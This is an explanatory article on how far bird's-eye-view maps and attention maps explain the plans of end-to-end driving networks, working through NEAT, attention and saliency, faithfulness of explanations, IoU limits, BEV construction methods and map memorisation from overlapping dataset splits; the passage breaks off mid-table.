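# Bird's-eye-view maps and attention maps as explanations of driving networks

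## What are bird's-eye-view maps and attention maps in a driving network?

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data, usually camera images, into a driving plan. Many of these networks also produce bird's-eye-view (BEV) maps and attention maps. A BEV map is a top-down grid of the area around the car, with a predicted class for each cell, such as road or vehicle. An attention map shows how much weight the network gave each part of the input at some step of its computation, and over a camera image it looks like a heat map. Both give people something to inspect between the input and the plan, but how much they explain the plan is disputed. The dispute matters in practice because crash investigators and safety auditors may want to rely on these maps.

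Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h towards a crossing twelve metres ahead, and a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb. The BEV map would show a strip of road cells in front of the car and a small cluster of pedestrian cells at the crossing. The attention map would be bright where the pedestrian stands in the front camera image and dark over the sky and buildings. The plan would be a short series of waypoints, or predicted future positions of the car, say one for every half second over the next two seconds. On an open road at that speed, the waypoints would be about four metres apart. Here the gaps would shrink to half a metre, and the last waypoint would be about eight metres ahead, short of the crossing.

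The network may well have detected the pedestrian, given her a large weight and braked because of her, but the displays alone do not establish this. The reason lies in how these networks differ from earlier systems.

### From modules to a single network

In the older, modular design, separate pieces of software handle different parts of driving. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five parts: sensing, perception, prediction and decision making, planning, and control. Real systems divide the work more finely. Stanley, the vehicle that won a 2005 driverless desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had around thirty modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020).

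At the crossing, a modular perception system would add the pedestrian to a list of objects, typically as a class label and a box with a position and a size. The planning module works from that list. If the car fails to brake, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian is on the list. If she isn't, perception failed; otherwise, the fault is in a later stage. The list is informative because it is on the decision path, the chain of computations from the sensors to the plan. A planner with no other input cannot have used anything that perception left out of the list.

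This design loses information. A labelled box doesn't show which way a pedestrian is looking, and often doesn't show how unsure the detector was. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a car hidden in the dark whose headlights reflect off other objects. A network with access to the whole image could learn to infer the car from the reflection, but a planner that receives only object locations could not. Errors also pass from one module to the next, so one misread traffic light can spoil everything after it. And a perception module tuned to detect all objects equally well is not necessarily tuned to what matters for driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts this mismatch among the "brittle interfaces" that it gives as the motive for the end-to-end approach.

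An end-to-end network removes the hand-designed interfaces and the inspection points that came with them: the object list, the predicted paths of other road users, and the planning module's explicit rules for weighing them against one another. Between the input images and the output plan, the network has only a very large set of unlabeled numbers. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems*, a 2021 paper, describes this as a lack of intermediate results for diagnosis. Its remedy is to attach extra output heads, small sub-networks that turn internal numbers into a readable prediction, and to train the whole system together.

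Most influential designs now keep some readable structure, such as maps or object representations. Guan and colleagues therefore call a system end-to-end if its parts are learned or coupled around the final driving task, whether or not it contains these structures. Such a system can display an object list or a map without using it as the interface between modules, the role it had in older designs.

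### How the network learns, and what else it outputs

Most end-to-end networks learn by imitation. Engineers record an expert driver, human or automated, as a series of pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and the action *a\** that the expert took in it. They then adjust the network's parameters until its output for each situation comes close to the expert's. Zhang and Ohn-Bar (2021), in *Learning by Watching*, write the version with waypoints as

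π(*s*) = *g*(*f*(*s*)),

where *f* is the learned function that predicts waypoints, *g* is a conventional controller that turns them into steering, throttle and brake, and π is the resulting driving policy. The part of a network that outputs the intended path is its planner. Waypoints have an advantage over raw steering commands here, because a person can draw them on a map and check whether they cross a kerb.

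The planner works on image features rather than directly on pixels. An earlier part of the network, the encoder, converts each camera image into these features. Each feature is a vector, or list of numbers, that summarises one patch of the image. *NEAT* (Chitta, Prakash and Geiger, 2021), for instance, obtains 64 patches from each image, with 512 numbers for each patch. Training, rather than a person, determines what the individual numbers encode.

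Engineers turn such features into a map with semantic segmentation, which usually assigns a class to each pixel of a photograph but for a BEV map assigns one to each cell of a grid laid over the ground. Zhang and Ohn-Bar use a grid with seven layers of zeros and ones, covering the road, lane marks, pedestrians, vehicles and the three states of a traffic light. The pedestrian at the crossing would be a few ones in the pedestrian layer.

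In that system the grid is an input to the driving policy, together with the car's speed, a navigation command and a second grid that marks what the car could not observe. Delete the pedestrian from the grid, and the policy has no other picture of the scene in which to find her. In many camera-based networks the BEV map is instead an auxiliary output, an output that engineers train alongside the plan and that the planner need not read. The encoder's features feed two branches, one ending in the map and the other in the waypoints, and training minimises a combined error of the form

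*L* = *L*(plan) + λ · *L*(map),

where λ sets how much the map counts. On a diagram of such a network the map sits at the end of a side road. Anyone could repaint it after the fact, and the plan would stay exactly as it was.

The side branch still has an effect because its errors shape the shared features during training. Guan and colleagues regard auxiliary tasks as one of the main reasons modern systems work at all, since they provide a denser training signal than the final path alone. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) lists object detection, semantic segmentation, depth estimation and the prediction of future occupancy as common choices. Some of these outputs are used only in training, and engineers can remove them from the finished system. Others stay visible while the car drives, which is useful for monitoring but does not by itself mean the planner uses them.

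Tampuu and colleagues suggest that an auxiliary output can help to diagnose a bad plan. If the map lacks a pedestrian, the shared features may have lacked her too, and the planner may have failed for the same reason. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, since the features might hold the information while the map branch fails to extract it. Inferring from a correct map that the planner took account of the pedestrian is weaker still. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) similarly argues that most existing approaches to interpretability, including auxiliary tasks, make a network somewhat more traceable without correctly identifying the factors that cause its decisions.

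### Two ways of testing the plan

Any claim about what a network's plan depends on also needs a way to measure the plan. Open-loop evaluation compares the planned path with the path a driver took in a recording. The network never controls the car, so its mistakes have no consequences. Closed-loop evaluation lets the network drive, usually in a simulator, and counts collisions, traffic violations and completed routes.

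Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree. Tampuu and colleagues report an experiment by Codevilla and others with 45 driving models, in which the mean squared error against recorded driving correlated only weakly with the rate of successful closed-loop trips (*r* = 0.39). Better-chosen open-loop measures had correlations above 0.6, which still leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. A small deviation that adds little error on a recording may carry a moving car into situations that the model's training data never contained.

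Three resources recur in this field:

- CARLA is a simulator for closed-loop driving.
- nuScenes is a dataset of real drives with camera, lidar and radar recordings, maps and annotations, which researchers mostly use for open-loop tests of planning.
- NAVSIM scores plans for safety, progress and comfort on real sensor recordings, in a simulation where other road users do not react to the car.

### Attention weights and gradient saliency

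An attention map comes from a specific operation. Let *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ be the feature vectors of *n* image patches. The network computes a score *s*ᵢ for each patch, which can be any number, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)).

The output of the operation is the weighted sum

*c* = *a*₁*f*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*f*ₙ.

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If three patches showing the pedestrian, the stripes of the crossing and the sky have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the pedestrian patch's score increases to 3, its weight rises to 0.84 and the sky's falls to 0.04, even though the sky's score has not changed. Attention weights are shares, so a dark region on the map is dark relative to the other regions.

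An attention map shows only the weight *a*ᵢ of each patch, but the patch contributes *a*ᵢ*f*ᵢ to the sum. A patch with a large weight therefore stands out on the map even if its feature vector is close to zero and it adds very little. The feature vector may also contain information from elsewhere in the image, because many encoders mix features between patches before this step. A network usually performs the operation many times, so any single attention map shows either a selection of the weights or an average of them. Researchers on language models have argued since 2019 over whether such weights explain a model's output at all.

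Gradient saliency produces heat maps that look much like attention maps but measure how sensitive an output is to each pixel. An analyst picks one number in a trained network's output, such as the forward distance *y* of the last waypoint, and computes how strongly *y* would respond to a tiny change in each pixel *x*ₚ. The size of that response, |∂*y*/∂*x*ₚ|, sets the pixel's brightness in the heat map. The method needs no attention mechanism and changes nothing in the network. Attention weights are part of the network's computation during both training and driving, and changing them can change the plan if the plan is computed from the weighted sum.

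A saliency map shows how sensitive the plan is to very small changes in the input. The plan may barely respond to slight changes in a pedestrian's pixels even if it would change completely without her. An attention map shows part of the network's actual computation, but only one step, and later steps may discard the result. In 2020, Tampuu and colleagues knew of no notable application of gradient saliency to end-to-end driving, though the method was popular in other fields.

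### Three questions about any display

It helps to ask three things separately about a BEV map, an attention map or any similar output:

- Can the information be read out of the network?
- Does the planner use it?
- Is it all that the planner uses?

Three networks could produce identical displays and identical plans at the crossing for different reasons. The first brakes because of the pedestrian and would drive on if the road were empty. The second has the pedestrian in its features and draws her correctly on the map, but its planner is only continuing a slowdown that had already begun. That planner relies on ego status, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and navigation command, which many networks receive as input. The third network's planner responds to the pedestrian only where there are painted stripes, so it would not brake for her twenty metres further down the road.

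Information about the pedestrian can be read out of all three networks. The network that follows its own slowdown does not use that information, and the one that needs the stripes uses it along with something the displays may not reveal. Reliance on ego status is plausible. Tampuu and colleagues describe networks that learned to predict their next speed from their current speed, because the two nearly always match in recorded driving, and that were then slow to move off after stopping at a light. Guan and colleagues warn that joint training can still lead a model to rely on ego status or route signals and underuse the cameras.

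These questions make precise two terms common in the literature on explanations. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it correctly identifies what the network's decision depended on. "It braked for the pedestrian" is equally plausible for all three networks, but it is faithful for one, false for another and incomplete for the last. An accurate map shows only what can be read out of the network. To explain the plan faithfully, it must at least show something the planner uses, and if someone offers it as the whole reason for the manoeuvre, it must not omit anything else important.

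The distinction comes from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. They treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which needs to be tested. One test is to erase the highlighted parts and measure how much the output changes, which gives evidence of whether the model uses them. Another is to keep only the highlighted parts and check whether the output stays the same, which gives evidence of whether the model uses anything else. Neither test is conclusive for camera images, because an image with an area greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, and the grey area itself may change the driving plan.

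Confusing the two properties can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who is given a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but unfaithful explanation for it, and suggest that this may be the worst case. A similar case in driving is the "Molly problem", which *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) takes from the International Telecommunication Union. An empty self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone, and there are no witnesses, so investigators have only what the vehicle recorded. A stored BEV map with the girl on it would show that the network contained information about her, but not whether the planner used it.

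Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be faithful for every input, and propose grading explanation methods by how faithful they are for a given model, task or range of inputs. For example, an attention map might explain braking at crossings fairly well but lane changes poorly. There is no agreed scale for such grades yet. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers still measure faithfulness through indirect proxies, which rest on different assumptions, and that the results can vary with the task and the model.

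## How does one network produce a map, an attention map and a driving plan?

NEAT, a network Chitta and colleagues built in 2021 for the CARLA simulator, produces a BEV map, attention maps and waypoints from one set of components. Guan and colleagues place it in a period when researchers were moving from networks that output steering commands to ones that output richer plans. Its driving scores are now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good worked example because it is small and documented in enough detail to trace the computation from camera images to braking.

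Map cells and waypoints are positions on the ground, but a camera pixel gives only a direction. To predict what will be at a spot twelve metres ahead one second from now, NEAT has to combine the pixels relevant to that spot. Which pixels are relevant depends on the shape of the road, the car's own motion and the motion of everything else. NEAT learns from examples which pixels to use, without explicit camera geometry.

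### From three images to 192 patches

One camera faces forward and the other two face 60 degrees to the left and right, together covering the half-circle in front of the car. NEAT uses only the current frame because several earlier studies had found that past frames can harm driving learned by imitation. An image network called ResNet-34 converts each image into 64 feature vectors, making 192 in all.

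The encoder adds an encoding of the car's speed and a learned code for the patch's position to each of these vectors. It then passes all 192 through a transformer, a network whose attention layers let each patch take in information from the others. Afterwards, the vector for a patch of the left image may contain information about the right image, and every vector may contain information about the speed.

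### Two rounds of attention for each query

The next component handles one query at a time. A query in NEAT consists of five numbers,

*p* = (*x*, *y*, *t*, *x*′, *y*′).

The first two give a position on the ground relative to the car, and *t* is either the present or one of four future time steps. The last two give the target location, a GPS point further along the route that may be hundreds of metres away. The network needs the target location because the correct waypoints at a junction depend on whether the route turns, which the images alone don't show.

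A small network *A* takes the query and a summary vector *c*, and returns one score for each of the 192 patches. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the weighted sum of the patch features becomes the new summary:

*c*ᵢ = softmax(*A*(*p*, *c*ᵢ₋₁)) · *F*,

where *F* is the table of 192 feature vectors and *i* counts the rounds. The starting summary *c*₀ is the plain average of all the patches. NEAT runs two rounds with the same network *A*, so the scores in round two can depend on what round one brought into the summary.

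A toy example with four patches and two numbers per patch shows the effect. The first number represents evidence of an obstacle and the second represents evidence of road surface, although the numbers in a real network have no such labels. The query is the spot on the crossing where the pedestrian stands, and the scores are invented.

| Patch | Features | Score, round 1 | Weight, round 1 | Score, round 2 | Weight, round 2 |
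|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | (4, 0) | 1 | 0.37 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Crossing stripes | (0, 4) | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Parked van | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Sky | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.04 |

The summary starts at (1.75, 1.00), the average of the four patches. Round one moves it to (1.87, 1.46), which still mixes the pedestrian with the road under her feet. Round two moves it to (3.36, 0.44), where the obstacle dominates.

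A second small network, the decoder, takes the query and the final summary and returns a semantic class and an offset. The class is none, road, obstacle, red light or green light. The offset is the displacement from the query's position to the waypoint for time *t*. If the car should be eight metres ahead at the last time step, the correct offset for a query at the crossing, twelve metres ahead, is four metres back towards the car. Every point on the ground thus gives an estimate of the same waypoint.

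To draw a BEV map, an engineer runs the decoder on a dense grid of positions and colours each cell by its class. To draw an attention map, the engineer overlays the 192 weights from the last round for one query on the three images. NEAT has a separate attention map for every query, so anyone who publishes one has to choose which query to show.

### Training the map and the plan together

For each training frame, Chitta and colleagues sample 64 points from the area up to 50 metres ahead and 25 metres to either side, across the present and the future time steps. The sampling favours rare classes, because otherwise nearly all the points would be road or empty ground. The simulator supplies the true class *s* at each point, and the expert's recorded drive supplies the true offset *o*. With hats marking the network's predictions, the joint loss is

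*L* = (1/*MN*) Σᵢ γᵢ Σⱼ [ ‖*ô*ᵢⱼ − *o*ⱼ‖₁ + λ · CE(*ŝ*ᵢⱼ, *s*ⱼ) ],

where *j* runs over the *M* = 64 points and *i* over the *N* = 2 rounds. The first term adds up the errors in the two coordinates of the offset. The second, the cross-entropy, is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. Predictions from the first round count for a tenth as much as those from the second (γ₁ = 0.1, γ₂ = 1). The value of λ is uncertain, since the paper's formula attaches it to the map error while its implementation notes give 0.1 as the weight on the waypoint error.

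Both terms correct all three components, so errors in the map also shape the features that the waypoint queries use.

### What reaches the controls

While the car drives, NEAT needs only two small sets of queries. For the waypoints, it places a 3 by 3 grid of queries in a 2.5-metre square centred on the car at each of the four future times, for a total of 36 queries. The nine queries at a given time each yield an estimate of the waypoint, and NEAT averages these estimates.

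The other set is a grid of 16 by 32 queries for the present time, reaching 50 metres ahead and 25 metres to the right. If the decoder assigns the red-light class to any of these 512 points, NEAT sets a flag. In the training labels, this class marks the ground within a fixed radius around the pole of the traffic light that governs the car.

*Supplementary Material for NEAT* (Chitta, Prakash and Geiger, 2021) gives the rules that turn these outputs into steering, throttle and brake. The controller sets the desired speed from the average spacing of the waypoints, and brakes if that speed is close to zero or too low relative to the car's current speed. It also brakes whenever the red-light flag is set, regardless of the waypoints. It normally steers towards the waypoint closest to four metres away, but under certain conditions, including a large difference between that direction and the direction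 of the target location, it steers towards the target instead. Some steering commands therefore come from the navigation input without passing through the attention mechanism.

A pedestrian at a crossing can slow the car only by changing the offsets for the 36 waypoint queries. One of the 512 red-light queries might fall on her position and return "obstacle", but the controller checks only for the red-light class. Relabeling her cells as empty road would therefore leave the plan unchanged. A waiting car might drive off, however, if the only red-light cells in the grid were changed to green.

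Only one class in NEAT's semantic map, red lights, is therefore used in the driving decision, and only within one area and at one moment. The rest of the map is auxiliary output, and the car can drive without computing it. Consistent with this, Chitta and colleagues measured 30.37 milliseconds per frame with the red-light queries and 18.60 without them.

### What the driving scores show about the map

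CARLA's driving score is the percentage of a route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, and running a red light by 0.70. On 42 routes with varied weather and daylight, NEAT averaged 65.10, against 62.69 for the expert it was trained to imitate. The expert, a rule-based program with access to the simulator's true state, completed more of each route but committed more violations. Each score had a spread of about two points over three evaluations, so the two were roughly level. On the 100 secret routes of the public CARLA leaderboard, NEAT scored only 21.83, third among the entries visible in July 2021.

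Chitta and colleagues also retrained NEAT without the semantic loss and reported that the full version was 30% better. According to the table in the supplement, this is a difference of about 30 points, from 36.29 without the loss to 67.04 with it, so the score nearly doubled. The map accuracies below are intersection over union, which is the number of test points that belong to a class in both the ground truth and the prediction, divided by the number that belong to it in either.

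| Version of NEAT | Driving score | Obstacle accuracy | Red-light accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, first training run | 67.04 | 0.798 | 0.688 |
| Default, second training run | 64.41 | 0.800 | 0.707 |
| Red-light flag held at zero | 47.62 | 0.798 | 0.688 |
| One round of attention | 46.13 | 0.827 | 0.717 |
| No training on the map | 36.29 | – | – |

Better shared features could produce a gain on their own, so the last row doesn't prove that the planner uses the map.

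The same experiments include a clearer example of a map that helps even though the network doesn't use it to drive. AIM, a simpler network that Chitta and colleagues used for comparison, predicts waypoints from a single summary of the images and scored 51.25. When they trained it to produce a BEV map as well, it scored 60.62. Neither its planner nor its controller takes the map as input, so the nine-point gain can only have come from better shared features.

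In NEAT, part of the gain probably comes from reading the map, through the red-light flag. Holding the flag at zero, with every weight in the network unchanged, lowered the score by about 19 points, which is direct evidence that the controller uses the red-light class. A version of NEAT with no training on the map cannot recognise a red light in its semantic output, so it has no working flag either. It is therefore best compared with the version whose flag is switched off, and those two differ by only 11 points. This split of the gain is rough, because each row of the table comes from a single evaluation and the two default runs differ by 2.6 points.

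A similar caution applies to the hybrid model that Chitta and colleagues offer as evidence for location-specific attention. The hybrid computes waypoints directly from the encoder's features, with no queries, and scored 33.63 to NEAT's 65.10. But they discarded its semantic output before driving, so it could not compute a red-light flag. NEAT without its flag scored 47.62, about 14 points more than the hybrid. Attention seems to help, but by less than the full 31-point gap.

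A more accurate map did not guarantee better driving, either. With one round of attention instead of two, NEAT mapped obstacles, road and both kinds of traffic light slightly more accurately, but its driving score fell by about 20 points. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the map to check how well the planner is working.

### What the published attention maps show

Chitta and colleagues say that NEAT's attention maps make it more interpretable, and they support this with pictures and one number. The pictures all come from one simulated route. For each frame, they drew random positions on the ground until one was labelled an obstacle, a red light or a green light, then displayed the attention map for that position. In the four frames in the paper, the attention weights concentrate on a cyclist, a green light, a vehicle and a red light. The supplement shows twelve more frames.

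These pictures are good evidence that NEAT has learned which part of the image corresponds to each position on the ground. When the position has a cyclist on it, the attention falls on the image patch showing the cyclist, though sometimes slightly to one side. Chitta and colleagues attribute these small displacements to the features, each of which draws on more of the image than its own patch.

The published attention maps are much weaker evidence about the plan. The waypoints come from 36 other queries, all for future times and within two metres of the car's centre, and neither the paper nor the supplement shows an attention map for any of them. In the crossing example, the query placed on the pedestrian might put 81% of its weight on her while the waypoint queries put theirs on the stripes or the kerb. Only the red-light pictures show attention that can affect a driving decision, because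 a query of that kind can raise the flag.

Chitta and colleagues picked one random ground position in each scene of their validation set and found the patch with the highest attention weight. They then checked whether the class that NEAT predicted for the position appeared anywhere in that patch, according to the simulator's labels. It did in 79.67% of scenes.

It is hard to say how good 79.67% agreement is without a figure for chance agreement, which neither the paper nor the supplement gives. Road and the catch-all class "none" are common both on the ground and in the images, so many matches could occur by chance. Suppose that NEAT predicts "none" at 50% of the random positions and road at 45%, and that a patch picked without regard to the position contains some unclassified surface, such as a building, 90% of the time and some road 60% of the time. Chance agreement would then be 0.50 ×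 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.72, before counting the rarer classes. If the two patch frequencies were 60% and 40%, it would be 0.48. These frequencies are invented, but they show that 79.67% could be a large improvement on chance or a small one. Comparing each prediction with the most-attended patch from a different scene would have shown which, with little extra work.

The average also includes almost no tests of the objects in the pictures. According to the supplement, red lights occupy 0.01% of the map area in the data and green lights 0.004%. If the random positions were spread evenly, two or three of the 20,000 validation scenes would have tested a red light. NEAT's attention could have missed the red light in all of those scenes without changing the reported percentage.

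The encoder mixes information across cameras, so even if the score were perfect, part of the influence of a bright patch on the pedestrian might come from a traffic light in another camera's image. NEAT without the transformer scored 62.93, only a few points lower, and its attention maps would have been easier to interpret.

### How later systems build the grid

NEAT processes queries one at a time instead of building a BEV grid, so a grid results only from running enough queries. Most later planners first build a complete grid of feature vectors and then attach other components to it, so they need a way to move image features onto the ground plane.

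The oldest method assumes that the ground is flat and projects each pixel to the point where its line of sight would meet the road. Roddick and Cipolla point out in *Predicting Semantic Map Representations from Images using Pyramid Occupancy Networks* (2020) that this works for nearby road layout but fails for anything that rises above the surface. If a camera is 2.3 metres above the road and a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall stands twelve metres away, her feet are projected to the right place, but the line of sight through the top of her head meets the road 46 metres from the camera, so her image stretches across 34 metres of road. On Argoverse, a dataset of real drives, the flat-ground method reached an intersection over union of 43.7% for drivable road, 7.5% for vehicles and 1.5% for pedestrians.

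Depth-based lifting replaces the flat ground with a learned guess about distance. In the method of Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, the network predicts two things for each image location: a feature vector *c* and a probability α for each of a series of depths, from 4 to 45 metres in steps of one metre. It then places a copy of the vector at every depth *d* along the line of sight, scaled by the probability of that depth:

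*c*(*d*) = α(*d*) · *c*.

If the network gives the pedestrian a probability of 0.6 at twelve metres and 0.2 at eleven and thirteen, it places a copy of her feature vector at each distance, weighted by those probabilities, so the correct distance gets the largest share. When the network is unsure, it can spread the vector along the whole line of sight. Each camera's known position and lens determine where every copy lies in space. The method then divides the ground into a 200 by 200 grid of half-metre cells and adds up the copies in each cell. It needs no depth sensor, because errors in the finished map are enough to train the depth estimates.

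Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) object in *BEVFormer* that the accuracy of such a grid depends on its depth estimates, and that mistakes in depth carry over into every later step. Their method instead starts with a grid on the ground and gives each cell its own learned query vector. It raises a vertical pillar over the cell, marks reference points on it at several heights, and uses the camera geometry to find where these points appear in the images. An attention operation then samples a few image features around each projected point and combines them in a weighted sum. For a cell on the crossing, the pillar passes through the pedestrian's legs and torso, and the projected points fall on her in the front image. Each cell also uses the grid from the previous moment, which helps with estimating speed and with objects that are temporarily hidden.

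BEVFormer and NEAT both use attention to connect a place on the ground with the images. BEVFormer restricts each grid cell to a few image points chosen geometrically, while NEAT can weight any of its 192 image patches. BEVFormer's attention weights indicate which image features went into a grid cell, but not whether the planner later used that cell.

Both lifting and queries produce a grid of unlabelled feature vectors, and an extra output head turns these into the coloured map on an engineer's screen. The term "BEV planner" is therefore ambiguous. It usually means a planner that works from the feature grid, which it can do with the coloured map switched off. Philion and Fidler's planner uses a map more directly, scoring candidate paths on a map of costs.

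Current planners use both constructions. Que, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* that most end-to-end planners still begin by lifting camera features into a dense BEV grid. In ResWorld, the recent planner they use for comparison, the depth network and BEV encoder account for 48.5 million of the 80.8 million parameters. *BEVCast* (2026) describes UniAD, an influential planner from 2023, as connecting a BEVFormer-style grid to perception, prediction and planning. VAD, another widely used design, keeps a BEV encoder, but its planner receives vectors for road users and map elements.

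Several groups now give the planner less of the grid, or none. SSR compresses the grid into 16 vectors that depend on the navigation command. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) masked the outer columns of the grid and merged blocks of neighbouring cells before the planner received the grid, and closed-loop driving improved significantly. SparseDrive replaces the grid with a set of vectors for individual objects and map elements. *GGDriver* (2026) uses no BEV representation and selects image patches along each path it is considering.

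Que and colleagues' planner also has no grid and is trained without object or map labels. Its 32 queries gather image features only for planning. On nuScenes, its planned paths were on average 0.296 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 0.302 for ResWorld, and it has 53% as many parameters as ResWorld. Such a network has no BEV map unless someone trains an extra output to produce one. It does have attention maps, and they come from the queries that produce the plan, unlike the published attention maps for NEAT. In one illustrated left turn, a third of one query group's attention goes to a learned placeholder that corresponds to no part of any image. The other group concentrates on a few patches from the rear cameras in all eight scenes that Que and colleagues inspected.

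## What does a bird's-eye-view map reveal about what the network perceives?

A BEV map is a prediction, so reading it starts with a comparison against ground truth, a map of what was really there. For recorded drives, where no simulator can supply it, annotators put 3D boxes around the objects in the sensor data, and researchers turn the boxes into a map. *Epipolar Attention Field Transformers for Bird's Eye View Semantic Segmentation* (2024), for example, projects each vehicle's box straight down and marks the ground it covers. A predicted map can disagree with the ground truth in four ways:

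| Disagreement | At the crossing | Driving error it could account for |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Road where the pedestrian stands | The car drives on |
| Invented object | A pedestrian on an empty crossing | The car brakes for nothing |
| Misplaced object | The pedestrian two metres too far away | The car brakes late or stops too close |
| Wrong class | A green light in place of a red one | The car drives off when it should wait |

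A map error is a possible explanation for a driving error only if it fits what the car did. A missed pedestrian can explain why the car drove on, but not why it braked. Drawing the plan on the predicted map helps to check the fit. If the plan leaves the real road but stays on the predicted one, the error in the predicted road position may explain the mistake, as long as the planner relies on the same information. If the plan leaves the predicted road too, that explanation fails. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) show an example of this in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. Two planners turned too far left and drove off the road, and the maps predicted by the same two networks also showed the car off the road.

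### What intersection over union hides

The usual score for a whole map is intersection over union (IoU), the same measure as in NEAT's map accuracies. As a formula for one class, it is

IoU = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* counts the cells that have the class in both maps, *FP* the cells that have it only in the prediction, and *FN* the cells that have it only in the ground truth. Cells that are empty in both maps don't count. This is an improvement on plain accuracy, since a map with no objects at all would get most cells right.

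A map of 50 by 50 metres with half-metre cells has 10,000 cells. A car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide covers 36 of them, so five cars cover 180. A pedestrian covers about one. If the cars and the pedestrian all belong to a single obstacle class, and the network makes no error except missing the pedestrian, the obstacle score is 180/181, or 99.4%.

Now suppose the network detects the pedestrian but places every car half a metre too far forward. Each car then shares 32 cells with its true position, and the score falls to 161/201, or 80%. Missing one of the five cars also gives 80% (145/181), so the score can't distinguish a missing car from this small and mostly harmless offset. Both maps score far below the one that omits the pedestrian.

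Giving pedestrians their own class solves only part of the problem. A network that misses the pedestrian now gets a pedestrian score of zero, but so does one that places her one cell to the side. *BEVal* (2024), which tests BEV models on datasets other than the one they were trained on, found that people had the lowest scores of any class across datasets and models. It attributes this to the datasets containing few people and to each person covering only one or two half-metre cells. A low pedestrian score can therefore come from poor perception or from a coarse grid.

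IoU also weights every cell equally, so a car 40 metres behind counts as much as one directly ahead. *Epipolar Attention Field Transformers* therefore also reports vehicle scores for each ten-metre band of distance. For a question about one manoeuvre, a list of the objects missed or falsely detected near the planned path would be more useful than any average.

### What the map format leaves out

Some gaps come from the map's format and would remain even if the network were excellent. For example, the list of classes is fixed. If a ladder has fallen off a lorry, NEAT has to label it as an obstacle, road or nothing, because its other two classes are for traffic lights. The softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, so it can't assign any to "something else".

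The coloured map also shows only the most probable class for each cell. If the network gives the pedestrian's cell a probability of 0.55 for road and 0.45 for pedestrian, the map shows plain road, just as it would if the probability of road were 0.99. Readers need the probabilities themselves to see how close the decision was.

The network also assigns a class to ground that no camera can see, either because it is outside every image or because something hides it. In the NAVSIM scenes that Poh and colleagues examined, this was 65% of the mapped area. The network has no direct evidence of what is behind a parked van, but training still rewards it for a correct answer there, so it learns what usually lies behind vans. For example, roads tend to continue and pavements to run alongside them. The map shows these guesses in the same colours as everything else, unless its designers add a separate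 layer for unobserved ground, as Zhang and Ohn-Bar did.

### Roads that the network remembers

A network can also fill in hidden ground from memory if its training data included a drive through the same place. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) showed how often standard tests allow this. The paper studied online mapping, in which a network predicts road edges, lane dividers and crossings from its current sensor data. The nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets divided their recordings by time, so the same street could occur in both the training and the test data. In nuScenes, 85.5% of test samples lay within five metres of a training sample, and in Argoverse 2, 41.9% did.

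Lilja and colleagues then divided both datasets by area, keeping similar proportions of residential, commercial and industrial zones in each part. This reduced the overlap to 1.1% for nuScenes and to zero for Argoverse 2. They retrained existing mapping networks and scored them by mean average precision, which counts a predicted line as correct if it runs close enough to a real one, with limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres. Scores fell by an average of more than 35 points out of 100 on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2. MapTRv2, the best camera-only network on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2. Networks that predict a grid of cells also did worse.

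Another experiment points to memory rather than harder test areas as the explanation. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. The extra frames raised the score by up to 24.9 points on the original division, but by at most 0.7 on the separated one. If they had taught the network more about roads in general, both scores should have risen. In one example, a network trained on the original division correctly drew a lane divider that was hidden behind trucks and barriers.

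Poh and colleagues found even more overlap in NAVSIM, where 89.6% of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. To rule out harder test areas as an explanation, they trained each network twice, once on the original split and once on an area-based one, and compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the version trained on the original split had often trained on other drives past the same spot. The table gives the IoU for Latent TransFuser, a planner that learns a BEV map as an auxiliary task. It uses only the current camera images, so it can't rely on earlier images of the hidden ground.

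| Class | Original division, visible | Original division, hidden | Separated areas, visible | Separated areas, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.634 | 0.594 | 0.538 | 0.396 |
| Walkway | 0.438 | 0.383 | 0.217 | 0.152 |
| Lane centre line | 0.245 | 0.263 | 0.106 | 0.073 |

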